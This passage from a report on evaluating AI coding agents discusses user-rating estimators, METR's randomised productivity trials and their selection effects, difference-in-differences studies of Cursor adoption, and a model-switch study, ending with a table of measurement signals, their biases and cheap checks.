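*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to users' ratings. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people on a web platform for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent stopped working, the platform asked the user to rate it from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5 percent of sessions, which left 1,747 to analyse.

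The researchers described each session by 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages, the kind of task, and whether the agent pushed code to the project's shared copy. They then trained a model to predict the rating from these features and combined its predictions with the real ratings:

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions).

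The second part adjusts for differences between the rated and unrated sessions, and λ sets the weight of that adjustment. Suppose the average rating is 4.1, and the model predicts an average of 4.2 for the rated sessions and 4.0 for the unrated ones. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (4.0 − 4.2), or 4.0. If the model's predictions are all too high by the same amount, the error cancels out.

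Chen and colleagues used this in A/B tests of different models and designs, and it narrowed the confidence intervals by an average of 39.5 percent. When they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 using ratings alone, the interval for the difference in satisfaction was −3.95 to 11.78 percent, which was inconclusive. Adding predictions narrowed it to 1.99 to 8.06 percent, showing higher satisfaction with Claude Sonnet 4.

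The size of that gain is puzzling, because the predictions correlated only weakly with real ratings (r = 0.29). Language models that read the whole session did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23. With the best choice of λ and plenty of unrated sessions, the method multiplies the variance by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.29 would narrow an interval by only about 4 percent. Narrowing it by 40 percent would take a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model had already been trained on the ratings in these tests, which would make the new intervals too narrow. A company copying the method should train the model on one set of rated sessions and run the comparison on another.

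The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues found that the two groups were similar on most features, although people who gave ratings sent more messages. The adjustment can account for recorded differences like that one, but not for silent users who were less happy than their sessions suggest, so researchers still need to follow up with people who don't answer.

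Users' ratings often disagreed with benchmarks. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven matching kinds of task, and 7.83 percent higher overall. The largest disagreement was over writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19.0 percent on the benchmark but trailed by 17.9 percent in users' ratings. Some of these comparisons rest on as few as 35 ratings. Seven kinds of task are also too few to show that benchmarks and ratings are unrelated in general, and for the two Claude models the correlation between them was 0.66.

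Ratings were also only weakly related to what people did with the code. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.117 with pushing code and 0.101 with committing it. A study that replaced one signal with the other would lose most of the information in the signal it dropped.

### Measured and perceived speed

The most careful way to get a human baseline is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed real tasks of up to about two hours and forecast how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

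| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39 percent |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38 percent |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24 percent |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20 percent |
| Measured | +19 percent |

The developers were slower with AI but believed it had made them faster, even after weeks of using it. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of +2 to +39 percent for the measured change in completion time, but their own estimate of −20 percent is far outside that range.

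The trial timed each task until the developer was satisfied with the change, including time spent revising it after review. It therefore counted the work of fixing or discarding unwanted output, which a merge rate leaves out. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. Setting the task list in advance also mattered, because with AI allowed, developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had forecast. A study that counted lines would have recorded that as a gain.

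The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew large, demanding projects very well. Becker and colleagues say it doesn't rule out large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks across 143 projects. As METR (2026) reports, tasks took the original developers 18 percent less time with AI (interval −38 to +9 percent) and the new ones 4 percent less (−15 to +9 percent). Both intervals include zero, but METR's larger concern was which developers and tasks were missing:

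- More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to this.
- Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
- Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI. One finished none of them.

Suppose AI cuts the time a developer spends by 5 percent on 60 tasks and by 50 percent on another 40, all of the same length. The true average saving is 23 percent. If the developer withholds half of the 40 from the trial, it measures about 16 percent, and if the developer withholds all 40, it measures 5 percent. Assigning the remaining tasks at random doesn't correct this, because the withheld tasks were never in the trial.

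METR therefore considers its new estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup. Separately, developers who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speedup at about 20 percent under assumptions deliberately chosen to produce a high estimate, compared with 6 percent in the raw results. The higher figure depends on guesses about people and tasks that nobody measured.

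A study of wanted output would face the same selection effect if it asked people to give up their agent for half their tasks. The human baseline would then contain mainly tasks where the agent helps least. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone a fixed list of tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would stop developers from withholding particular tasks but make them harder to recruit. A company choosing only between two agents can avoid most of the problem by randomly assigning each task to one of them, since nobody has to work without AI.

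### Comparing organisations before and after

When random assignment isn't possible, researchers can compare groups that a change reached with groups it didn't. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago did this in a 2025 paper on the research site SSRN, after Cursor introduced an agent and later made it the default way to generate code. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not.

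The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. If weekly merges rose from 100 to 150 in the first group and from 100 to 108 in the second, the estimated effect would be a 39 percent increase (150 ÷ 108 ≈ 1.39). These counts are invented, but Sarkar did find a 39 percent increase in weekly merges after the agent became the default. The method assumes that, without the agent, merges would have changed by the same proportion in both groups.

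Sarkar used reverts to check that the organisations weren't simply merging worse code, and found no significant change in the revert rate over the following six months. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) adds that the share of bug fixes fell. Both findings are some evidence against a sharp drop in quality. But reverts are so rare that a moderate increase could easily be missed, and with only eight organisations in the comparison group, one unusual organisation could shift the result. Merges can also rise because people split the same work into smaller pull requests.

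Reverts also miss slower kinds of damage. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that did not. The adopters wrote code faster for a short time, but had lasting increases in code complexity and in warnings from automatic code checkers. Both problems make code harder to maintain, but neither necessarily leads anyone to revert a change. A field study can run such a checker on every merged change and add the results to the ledger with little extra work.

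The groups need similar users. Otherwise, one team could have a higher acceptance rate than another just because its members are more experienced. In Sarkar's data, developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code at a 6 percent higher rate, and those who planned before asking for code also accepted more of it.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) combines several signals in one design. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these users before, during and after the suspension and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8. In a second analysis, Hua followed developers who switched to newer Claude models at other times in 2026.

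| Measure | Effect of access to Fable 5 | Effect of switching to a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within 7 days, in points | +1.4 (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merges per week, in percent | Not estimated | +2.4 (−4.9 to +10.2) |
| Reverted within 30 days, in points | 0.0 (−0.4 to +0.4) | Too few reverts |
| Failed an automated check, in points | Not estimated | +0.3 (−1.4 to +2.0) |

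None of these changes was statistically significant. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older models could already do.

However, the merge rate had little room to rise. Before the upgrades, developers got 94.5 percent of their pull requests merged within a week, and 83.8 percent of developers had every one merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95 percent were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90 percent had no approval from any other account, so most merges reflect only the author's decision.

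An improvement could also have occurred before developers opened pull requests, which GitHub doesn't record. Suppose a developer needs 100 requests to get enough usable code for 50 pull requests from the older model, but only 60 from the newer one, and merges 47 either way. The merge rate stays at 94 percent, while merges per request rise from 47 to 78 percent. Hua's results are good evidence that better benchmark scores didn't raise the merge rate, but weaker evidence that developers gained nothing, because the study could not count requests, abandoned attempts or the time people spent.

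### Choosing checks for each signal

Few companies can afford to run a randomised trial, a blind review and a follow-up survey at once. METR (2026) notes that observational data are plentiful and relatively cheap but usually suffer from selection effects, and that surveys are also cheap but people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities accurately. Adding a small check for a signal's main bias is often more useful than collecting the same signal from more people.

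| Signal | What it captures | Main bias | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pass rate | Correct behaviour on the tested inputs | Tests that are too loose or too strict | Read a random sample of passes and failures |
| Blind expert review | Whether a maintainer would take the work | Inconsistent reviewers and small samples | Mix in human work and known faults |
| Acceptance rate | The first decision to take a suggestion or edit | People accept before they have read the code | Count what remains at the commit |
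| Share of agent lines committed | What the requester saved | Abandoned sessions are missing, and useful drafts count as waste | Count sessions that end without a commit |
| Pushback rate | Objections that users voice | Dissatisfied users who stay silent | Read a sample of sessions with no complaint |
| Merge rate | The decision to add a change to the project | Authors who merge their own work | Count merges that another person approved |
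| Revert rate | Merged changes that someone undid | Rare events and removals by hand | Search for later deletions of the same lines |
| Code survival | Lines that nobody has changed or deleted | Unused code survives while popular features change | Log whether the feature runs |
| Immediate rating | Satisfaction on delivery | Few answers, and faults that users haven't found yet | Ask the same people again after 30 days |
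| Regret survey | The user's judgement after living with the work | People who don't answer | Phone a random sample of them |
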